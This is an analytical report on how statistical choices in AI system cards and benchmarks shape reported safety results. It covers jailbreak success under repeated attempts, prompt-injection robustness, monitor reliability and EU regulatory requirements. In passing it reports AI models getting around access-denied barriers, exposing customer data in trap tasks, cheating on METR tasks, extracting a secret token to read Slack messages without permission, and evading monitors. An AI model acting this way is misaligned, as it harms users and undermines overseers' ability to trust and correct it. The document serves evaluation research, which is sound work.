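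| Voting over several answers | Raises scores on questions the model usually gets right and lowers them on the rest | Voting in refusal tests, which hides occasional failures |
| Mean, best run or best snapshot | The best result is higher than the mean | The best result for refusals, the mean for dangerous capabilities |

Developers have good reasons for many of these choices. For example, low reasoning effort may match what most customers use. But readers can correct for a choice only if the developer states it, and published results seldom include the full settings.

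### Settings that change the answers

Temperature matters most when an attacker can repeat a request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta. With one answer per request, all three of their graders found that the model never complied. They then sent each request 100 times in its original wording at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The strictest grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

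A very small failure rate could produce that result. If every request had the same 0.7% chance of a harmful answer on each try, half of them would yield one within 100 tries. At temperature zero, the 100 answers would have been nearly identical, and the model would probably have looked as safe as it did on one try. The researchers tested one old, small model and had not validated the grader for this use, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about current frontier models.

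Reasoning effort has a less predictable effect on misbehaviour. In one test in the Astra card, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find a workaround but also to notice that it is being tested, so the rates at lower effort could be higher or lower.

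Models can also write different amounts of reasoning at the same effort setting. OpenAI tested how well a monitoring model could spot misbehaviour by reading another model's written reasoning. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol, and its reasoning was far harder to monitor. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared passages of equal length, especially long ones. OpenAI published both comparisons, but the second alone would have made Astra look easier to monitor than it is at medium effort, a setting that people use.

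Limits on tokens, time or steps lower capability scores, because a model that reaches the limit fails a task it might have finished. OpenAI similarly describes its capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs, more prompting, further training or different supporting software could all reveal more capability.

A coding agent combines a model with a harness, a program that supplies the model's tools and standing instructions. The choice of harness can change safety results as much as capability results. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with up to five harnesses on 212 tasks that each contained a trap, such as a malicious software package. GLM-5.3 caused verified harm on 28.4% of tasks with Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and on 77.0% with OpenAI's Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks with both harnesses, so a difference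 in skill does not explain the gap.

The researchers suspect that the standing instructions explain the difference. Codex tells the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and Mini-SWE-agent has no such line. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but went ahead because it decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled that out. Codex did not always have the highest rate of harm. Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of tasks with Codex and 33.3% with Anthropic's Claude Code. All these runs had the programs' approval checks switched off, so the rates do not apply to stricter configurations.

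### The virology test in two answer formats

An answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick a single correct option. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct statement, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44%.

Guessing succeeds much less often in the second format. With four statements, a guesser picks the one correct option a quarter of the time, but picks the exact set of true statements only about one time in 15. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A regulator who saw only the two scores of 59% could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology problems.

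An interval of about 5 points either side would not have warned the regulator. Changing the format moved o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24. (The o3 report also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for a little of the change.)

### What a 2% attack success rate becomes after 100 attempts

Suppose a developer tries 500 attack prompts once each and 10 succeed, for an attack success rate of 2%. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure in deployment.

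If every prompt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A test would also find a 2% success rate if 2% of the prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, but then the rate would stay at 2% however often the attacker tried. Real attacks usually fall between these extremes, with most prompts succeeding less than 2% of the time and a few much more often.

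| How the 2% is spread over prompts | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Most prompts below 2%, a few well above | 2% | 15% | 52% | 80% |
| 2% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

(The middle row uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, with α = 0.4 and an average of 2%.)

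With one run per prompt, all three rows would give about 10 successes and 490 failures. Testing 5,000 prompts once each would not help, because every row would then give about 100 successes. To distinguish the rows, the developer has to retry some prompts. Retrying only the 10 that succeeded would be enough to tell the two extremes apart, since all 10 would succeed again in the bottom row and probably none would in the top row. Predicting the result after 1,000 attempts is harder, because it depends on the prompts that have not succeeded yet.

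Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried each of 159 harmful requests 100 times, fitted a beta distribution to the results, and used it to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. When the number of attempts, K, is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly proportional to K^(−α), where α is a parameter of the fitted distribution. If α = 0.4, about 40% of the requests that have never succeeded after K attempts will still not have succeeded after 10K attempts.

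Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and grader, the predictions missed the true rate by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into the formula above, missed by 12.04 points and erred on the low side. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries can never succeed, but a request with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The test covered two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Feng and colleagues caution that a fitted curve applies only to the requests, attack, model and grader that produced it.

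The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals did worse on one attempt than one that adds text written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts it had overtaken the other, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests against 75.2%. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a story by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both to five candidate answers, the story attack led by 66% to 16%, although they had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. A card that reports only the strongest attack at one attempt may therefore leave out the attack that would work best for an adversary who keeps trying.

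### Success by number of attempts in the Astra card

The Astra card reports some results by number of attempts. In one test, automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI plots what it calls the worst-case defender success rate against the attacker's budget. At a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds on a request only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The curve therefore never rises as n grows, and its slope shows which row of the table above is the closest match. A nearly flat curve means the model is likely to fail on a few requests and rarely fails on the rest. A steadily falling curve means it has a small chance of failing on each of many requests.

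The formula for independent attempts does not fit attackers who learn as they go, so it can't be used to extend this curve past the largest budget OpenAI tried. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training, which makes the result better evidence about new attackers than a test with attackers it had trained against.

For the prompt-injection test run with Gray Swan, OpenAI plots the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Taken alone, Sol's rate of 27.0% at 15 attempts is consistent with two extremes. If every scenario had a 2.1% chance of success per attempt, the rate would reach 88% at 100 attempts. If attacks always succeeded in 27% of scenarios and never in the rest, it would stay at 27%. For Astra, whose rate at 15 attempts was 8.5%, the same extremes give 45% and 8.5% at 100 attempts. The rates at 1 and 10 attempts narrow these ranges, and OpenAI could easily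 have printed them beside the figures for 15.

OpenAI reports another prompt-injection result in the card as an average per query, with robustness rising from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the earlier failure rate of 3.77%, and a 19% chance at the later rate of 0.21%. The improvement is large by either measure, but the 99.79% figure is not comparable with a worst-case rate from the same card, because it is a rate per attempt and the worst-case rate covers many attempts.

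The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. These help readers judge chance error in that test, but they don't show how the rates would change if the attacker tried again.

### Averages, votes and best results

Once a developer has several answers to each item, it has to choose how to combine them. If a model complies with a particular harmful request 10% of the time and is asked five times, its average compliance rate is 10%. The chance that it complies at least once is 41%, in a majority of the five attempts 0.9%, and in all five 0.001%. A system card could report any of these as an attack success rate over five attempts.

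*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, because it studies how reliably an attack works. Under that rule the rate falls as attempts increase, whereas it rises under the usual rule, which counts a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker can test a safeguard repeatedly, only the usual rule is a safe basis for claims about it. In the coding-agent benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Code produced harm in at least one of four runs on 20.9% of tasks, so the average rate per run must be between 5.2% and 20.9%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a report has to state which one it uses.

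Voting is more common in capability tests. The developer collects several answers and scores the most frequent one. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, at least three of five answers will be correct 68% of the time, but at 40% per answer, that falls to 32%. Voting usually raises scores because correct answers match, while wrong ones tend to vary. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used a vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently stopped voting and added tools. A voted score is a reasonable upper estimate of what a determined user could get from a model, but comparing it with a single-answer score is misleading.

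A reader can estimate how much reporting the best run inflates a score. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 runs will on average be 3.5 points above the mean, the best of 10 will be 4.6 points above, and the best of 25 will be 5.9 points above. A developer that ran the evaluation more times would therefore tend to report a higher score for the same model.

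For a claim that a capability is absent, this bias is on the cautious side. In the Astra card, for example, one test has the model predict how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a level of concern of 0.60. OpenAI put the higher figure in its table and gave both in the text. Removing refusals should not make a model worse at this, so the gap of 0.05 probably reflects run-to-run variation or differences in training. Either way, it gives a rough idea of how much one result on this test can be trusted. Sol scored 0.30, only a little lower.

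If a developer tests ten snapshots for misbehaviour and releases the one with the lowest rate, that rate is probably too low, because the choice favours snapshots that happened to score low in the test. Retesting the chosen snapshot and reporting the new rate removes this bias. For dangerous capabilities, the cautious choice is to report the highest score from any snapshot, provided that the card identifies that snapshot and also gives the released model's score.

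### Changing set-ups on one coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows how much a test's set-up can change between releases. It is a capability test that developers use mainly to show progress in coding, but such changes also matter for safety tests, which fewer outsiders can rerun.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the benchmark's 500 problems and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It appears to have kept that set-up for Opus 4.5, whose score is an average over 5 runs. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 runs. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos, it went back to 5 runs, at maximum reasoning effort. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems and averaged over 4 runs. Google averaged Gemini 3's results over 10 runs.

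These changes have different effects. Going from 5 runs to 25 slightly more than halves the part of the standard error that comes from run-to-run variation, but does not push the score up or down. Turning reasoning on probably raises the score, so part of any gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from the setting. Leaving out problems can move the score either way. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems would score between 76% and 81% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

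None of this shows that developers inflate their scores. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of AI models, compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. (Mistral's published score came from an outside tester it had endorsed.) No difference was statistically significant, and Epoch found no sign that anyone had used voting to raise a score. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could easily have missed a 3-point difference in any one model. It covers one model per developer from 2023 to 2025, on a public test that anyone can check, so it can't rule out larger effects on private safety tests.

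### Why an interval does not cover the scoring rule

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the reported result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same runs, depending on how it scored those in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures rather than successes lowers the estimate.

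A confidence interval doesn't cover the choice of how to count cheating, because that rule would be the same in every repetition of the test. Each of the three estimates could have its own interval, and more runs would not bring the estimates closer together. Averaging them would not help either, because they measure different things. The lowest measures what Sol can do within the rules, and the highest measures how often its result passes the check by any means.

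In the jailbreak study, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while one that checked for specific, convincing help counted 4. Treating the 150 cases as independent gives 95% Wilson intervals of 92% to 98% and 1% to 7%. Many of the apparent successes only translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed for Vicuna.

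Developers can deal with this by publishing the result under each defensible rule, as OpenAI does for its four main biology tests. On three of them, counting refusals as correct adds 4 to 15 points but leaves Astra on the same side of the level of concern. Because OpenAI published both scores, readers can see that the choice of rule changes the outcome only on the fourth, which tests tacit laboratory knowledge.

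## Comparing a score with a threshold, an earlier model or human performance

When a developer compares a score with a threshold or another score, both can be uncertain. An earlier model's score has its own chance error, and a threshold based on human experts' scores depends on which experts took the test.

### A 33-question test with a limit of 80%

Suppose a developer used a 33-question test, the same size as the private bioweapons test in the Claude Opus 4 card, and set a hypothetical threshold of concern at 80%. A model with 25 right answers would score 76%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%, so its true rate could be above or below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 85% would score below the threshold about 22% of the time.

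The developer could use one of three rules: clear the model if its score is below 80%, if the lower limit of its interval is below 80%, or only if the upper limit is below 80%. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong result when the model answers each question once and the questions are unrelated.

| Rule for clearing a model | Right answers that clear it | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 85% | Chance of flagging a model with a true rate of 70% |
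|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 80% | 26 or fewer | 22% | 9% |
| Lower limit below 80% | 30 or fewer | 89% | 0.1% |
| Upper limit below 80% | 21 or fewer | 0.2% | 73% |

The lower-limit rule flags a model only when the evidence shows that it is over the limit. Scientists use a similar standard before they announce a discovery, but here a model that is over the limit has about a 90% chance of being cleared. The upper-limit rule almost never clears such a model, but it flags most models with a true rate of 70%. The developer can reduce these false alarms by writing more questions. With 330 unrelated questions, the upper-limit rule would flag the 70% model only about 1% of the time.

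With 22 to 30 right answers, the interval contains 80%, so the result is inconclusive. Anthropic used the word "inconclusive" in the Fable 5.1 card for the result of its influence-campaign test. That is more informative than "below the threshold" when the result could fall on either side, but a regulator also needs to know which safeguards apply in the meantime.

The developer should fix the rule before running the test, since otherwise it can call an unwelcome result inconclusive. STREAM's criteria include whether a report states what would falsify its conclusions and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Reed and colleagues found no such concrete conditions in any of the three reports they rated.

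### Thresholds that are uncertain themselves

The Astra card includes a real case similar to the invented one. OpenAI tested whether the model could debug 41 problems from OpenAI's own research experiments, and Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41. OpenAI describes this score as below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement, but does not give the threshold in that sentence. The 95% interval runs from 63% to 88%, so the result would clear the model under the upper-limit rule only if the threshold was above 88%.

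The upper-limit rule also matters for OpenAI's test of faulty laboratory protocols, where Astra scored 41.36% against a threshold of 54%. That score is possible with three answers to each of the 108 questions (134 right out of 324), but not with one answer to each. When OpenAI counts refusals as successes, the score is 45.37%. The upper limit of the interval around that score is between 50.8% and 54.8%, depending on how much the answers to the same question agree. If the upper limit is 54.8%, the rule would not clear the model on this test. The overall decision would have been the same, because OpenAI was already treating Astra as High in biology.

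The 54% threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists' scores. A 95% interval for the 80th percentile of all such scientists would run from about the 12th-lowest of the 19 scores to the highest. OpenAI based its 36.4% threshold for another test, on errors in unpublished protocols, on 12 experts. The chance that all 12 would score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Astra scored 48.44% on that test, so the result would change only if the threshold were more than 12 percentage points too low.

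Other thresholds come mainly from judgement. OpenAI says it is difficult to set an indicative threshold for its three new tests of advanced biological design, and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers can't calculate an interval for such a threshold, but the spread of the experts' answers would show how much they disagreed. A regulator would want to know, for example, if half of them would have chosen a level that the model had already reached.

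### Two models on the same questions

When two models take different tests, or their developers publish only overall scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Miller notes that a reader can use this formula even when the two reports used different random subsets of a test's questions.

OpenAI's appendix to the Astra card reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cyber requests (interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and the smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% (83.8% to 90.5%). Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so the overlap here doesn't show that the models are equally robust. The figures fit a set of 400 prompts, of which Astra refused 366 and Luna 350. This gives a difference of 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.2, and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 8.2 points, which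 just includes zero.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models received the same prompts. A paired comparison uses only the prompts on which the models gave different results, since the others don't favour either model. Astra refused 16 more prompts than Luna, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the two disagreed:

- If they disagreed on 76 prompts, the split was 46 to 30 in Astra's favour. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.
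- If they disagreed on 40 prompts, the split was 28 to 12, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

These percentages are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same true rate. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Here the reader can't tell whether the difference between the two scores is significant without knowing how many prompts the models disagreed on.

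The general formula subtracts a term for how closely the two models' results match from question to question:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

In one of Miller's examples, where the correlation is 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. He recommends that reports comparing models give the difference, its standard error and the correlation. Developers who ran both models on the same questions already have these figures.

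A statistically significant difference in scores may not reflect a difference in capability. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, D'Oro and colleagues' replay script scored 41.5%, while the model it copied scored 32.7%.

### How much data it takes to detect a change

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to attack from start to finish. The earlier checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means that if the nine successes were spread at random over the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time.

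The test was too small to rule out an improvement either. Statistical power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. To reach the usual target of 80% power, AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each. With 3 successes for the earlier checkpoint, the later one would have needed at least 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant. Because only large observed differences reach significance in small tests, those that do tend to exaggerate the true difference.

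For a threshold decision, the later checkpoint's own result may be more useful than its comparison with the earlier one. The later checkpoint completed the range in six of ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 83%. This is strong evidence that it can complete the range fairly regularly, whether or not the earlier checkpoint could do so as often.

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. On its 226 vulnerability challenges, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On its ten longer attack scenarios, Astra solved 9 at least once and Sol solved 6, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.30). Even if Astra solved all six scenarios that Sol solved and three more, a paired test would give p = 0.25.

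Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed in a paired comparison. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the developer wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' pass rates. For each model, σ² is the average variance between runs on the same question, and K is the number of runs per question. Miller's example sets ω² at 1/9 and leaves out variation between runs. The developer then needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. If each model answers each question once and σ² is 1/6 for both, a value Miller uses elsewhere, the number rises to about 3,900.

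| True difference between the models | Questions needed with very many runs of each | Questions needed with one run of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,700 | 35,000 |
| 3 points | 970 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 350 | 1,400 |
| 10 points | 90 | 350 |

The table's numbers assume that pass rates vary widely between questions. A test on which both models nearly always succeed has less variance and needs fewer questions to detect the same difference in points. Under the table's assumptions, a small private test of 33 questions with one run per question has 80% power only if the models differ by at least about 33 points. Unlimited runs per question would lower the required difference to 16 points.

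### Regressions described as not statistically significant

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model generally handled disallowed image requests better than Sol did, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Astra therefore scored lower than Sol on hate images, but OpenAI judged that chance could explain the drop. That statement doesn't show how large a real drop the test could have missed.

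Suppose the test had 200 requests, and Sol responded safely to 97% of them and Astra to 95%. (These numbers are invented.) Astra's score would be 2 points lower, with an interval from a drop of 5.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the difference would not be significant. But the data would also be consistent with a rise in unsafe responses from 3% to almost 9%. With only 20 requests, even a much larger drop would not have been significant, so a smaller test makes it easier for a developer to report no significant regression.

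To support a claim that a model is no worse than its predecessor, the developer needs an equivalence test or its one-sided version, a non-inferiority test. The developer decides how large a drop would matter, for example 2 points, then checks whether the confidence interval for the difference excludes a drop of that size. If both models truly responded safely 96% of the time, the developer would need about 1,500 requests to have an 80% chance of showing this, or fewer with a paired analysis. With too little data, the interval is too wide to exclude the drop, and the test doesn't support the claim.

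OpenAI uses the phrase for three more regressions in the appendix on the smaller GPT-6 models: Sol's score on extremism, Luna's on sexual content involving minors, and Luna's on self-harm among users under 18. It reports most of its gains without saying whether they are significant. For example, it says that GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor on all six tests for users under 18, but not whether any of the differences exceeds chance. A reader who discounts the regressions as noise should hold the gains to the same standard.

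### Half as many misalignment flags

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Sol and Astra. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34. In the card's overview, OpenAI describes this as roughly half as many flags for Astra over more than 54,000 tasks.

Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, each of the 107 flags would have an even chance of coming from either one, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The reduction is 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. The width of that interval depends much more on the 107 flags than on the 54,218 tasks, so citing "more than 54,000 tasks" makes the estimate sound more precise than it is.

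The remaining uncertainty is mostly systematic. The monitor that raised the flags reads the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning much less revealing than that of earlier models. If the monitor catches the same share of both models' misbehaviour, that share cancels out of the comparison. But if it catches Astra's less than half as often as Sol's, Astra may misbehave just as often. OpenAI has some evidence against such a large gap. When it instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. But such attacks are unusually easy to recognise, and in other tests Astra sometimes got past monitors of this kind when instructed to.

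Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness that a task might be a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. To check whether this explained the result, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown awareness, and found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. The check can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, accepts that Astra is safer than Sol in practical use but disputes the claim that it is "better aligned". It asks OpenAI to write "better on the evals" if that is what OpenAI means. The commentary argues that a model that never breaks a rule where it would certainly be caught may simply have learned when it is being watched. It would have counted a drop in rule-breaking of up to about 50% to 75% as good news, which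 is its answer to the objection that this reasoning treats any result as bad news. It holds that suspicion should grow as the rate gets close to zero. By that standard, the halving of flags is more reassuring than the planted-target test, in which Astra made no attacks.

According to the commentary, OpenAI's announcement called Astra the most aligned model available. The card doesn't support that claim, because it compares Astra's flags only with those of Sol, another OpenAI model, and not with those of Anthropic's or Google's models.

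### Comparisons with people

Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, since a model that does worse than experts probably adds little to what they can already do. They added the expert scores missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro report and found that the model outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score within the margin of error does not rule out the risk, because the model's true score could equal or exceed the experts'.

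The people and the model may also have taken different tests. On the virology test in that comparison, the experts had to identify every correct statement, while the model only had to pick one option, so the comparison overstates the model's skill relative to theirs.

The 80% threshold on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge is a consensus score, calculated from the experts' most common answer to each question. A single expert would probably score lower, so a model below 80% could still do better than the typical expert.

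In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised uplift trial in laboratory biology with 153 participants. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These figures are consistent with 4 of 77 people with AI help and 5 of 76 without.

The trial found no significant difference, but one may still exist. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI help to 7 points better, and a 7-point improvement would roughly double the completion rate. If AI help did double the rate, a trial of this size would miss the effect at least seven times in ten. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

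A later statistical analysis pooled the separate laboratory tasks, which increased the number of successes analyzed. It estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI help cutting the success rate by about a quarter to raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without it.

A developer who cited the first result as evidence of no uplift would be claiming too much, as would a critic who cited the second as evidence of a 40% increase. To conclude that AI help makes no important difference, a developer would have to say in advance what increase would matter. If it chose 1.5 times, the upper limit of 2.62 would be far too high. Even if the estimate had been exactly 1.0, the trial would have needed about two and a half times as much data to bring the upper limit down to 1.5. The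 participants also used AI models from mid-2025, so a more precise result would still not settle the question for a model released in late 2026.

### What many comparisons in one card do to chance findings

A significance test with a 5% cutoff finds a difference 5% of the time when none exists. A card with 20 independent comparisons between two equally safe models would have a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95^20). With 100 comparisons, about five would be significant by chance, and a developer could present the favourable ones as progress.

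The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 0.05 cutoff by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but each comparison needs almost twice as much data for the same power. The correction favours the developer in tests for regressions, because it makes a real decline harder to detect. A cautious reader would use the stricter cutoff for claims of improvement and the ordinary one for signs of harm, and ask the developer to retest any apparent decline on new prompts. If the decline was due to chance, the retest would show a significant decline only 2.5% of the time.

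The misalignment monitor sorts flags into 11 categories. OpenAI reports that flags for searching for credentials were more common for Astra than for Sol, while flags in most other categories fell. If no category had really changed, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one of 11 independent comparisons was significant at the 5% level. Without the number of flags, a reader can't judge whether the increase is due to chance. One of the four severe cases that OpenAI describes is a reason to take it seriously, since Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

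Several results that are not significant on their own can be significant together. If there were no real change, ten independent tests would all show a decline only about one time in 1,000 (0.5^10), even if each decline was too small to be significant. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol's six gains out of six on the under-18 tests are better evidence than any one of them, since chance would produce six gains only one time in 64. Luna's five gains out of six are weaker evidence, because chance would produce at least five about 11% of the time. These figures assume that the tests are independent, but if one grading model is used for all six, a change in it could move every score in the same direction.

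## What laws and standards ask for and what a regulator can request

Readers often can't tell whether one model is safer than another without a number that only the developer has, such as how many prompts gave different results for the two models. Neither EU law nor California's SB 53 requires developers to publish that number, or even a confidence interval. The EU's regulator can privately request both, and two voluntary standards call for measures of uncertainty in evaluation reports.

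### Statistical content in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues. The article sets no sample size and doesn't mention confidence intervals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

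The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, provides the detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence as a way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

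Signatories to the safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary's examples of how to show this begin with "large enough sample sizes; measuring statistical significance and statistical power", and include re-running tests several times under different conditions.

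These are only examples, and the drafters note that the way to demonstrate validity will vary with the risk and the method. The chapter sets no minimum number of items or runs and does not mention confidence intervals. A signatory that asked 33 questions once each would not break any numerical rule. To object, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to argue that the test was too small to support the developer's conclusion.

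The AI Office receives much more than the public does. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory to the Code must send the Office a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. It must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A public system card without any uncertainty intervals could therefore be consistent with the Code.

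The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to check it for faults. If 10% of the transcripts contained a fault, such as a broken tool, five random samples would include none of the faulty transcripts 59% of the time. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the Code commits signatories to supply a "sufficiently large number".

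Chance error has the most direct legal effect in the rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer may skip outside evaluation and the public summary if it shows that a new model meets this description compared with a model it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older model on each of a set of light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".

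The Code doesn't define that margin, though it can determine whether a model qualifies. On ten unrelated benchmarks, an equally capable new model would score lower on all ten only about one time in 1,000, so hardly any model could qualify without some margin. But if the developer used the test's 95% interval as the margin, a smaller test would make it easier to qualify. For two models scoring around 50%, a difference of up to 14 points would fall within the margin on 100 questions, but only up to 4 points on 1,000. The drafters also tell signatories to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin, which should make a noisy test harder to pass. A regulator who receives such a claim should ask how the developer calculated the margin and whether it made qualifying easier or harder.

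### Powers to request information and test a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if that information is insufficient. Neither article lists or excludes statistical details. The Commission could request run counts under Article 91 if it needed them to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous.

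Both powers have applied since 2 August 2026. SCL, a British association for technology law, notes in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* that enforcement for models already on the market starts a year later. An implementing regulation on evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access, the selection of independent experts and the protection of confidential information. The law firm CMS reported that the draft allowed the Commission to require access through APIs, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

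With that access, the Commission could repeat a test and measure the run-to-run variation itself, but it would still need the developer's questions and scoring method to repeat a private test. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, an access request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. A regulator therefore needs a specific reason, such as a score whose interval could include the threshold.

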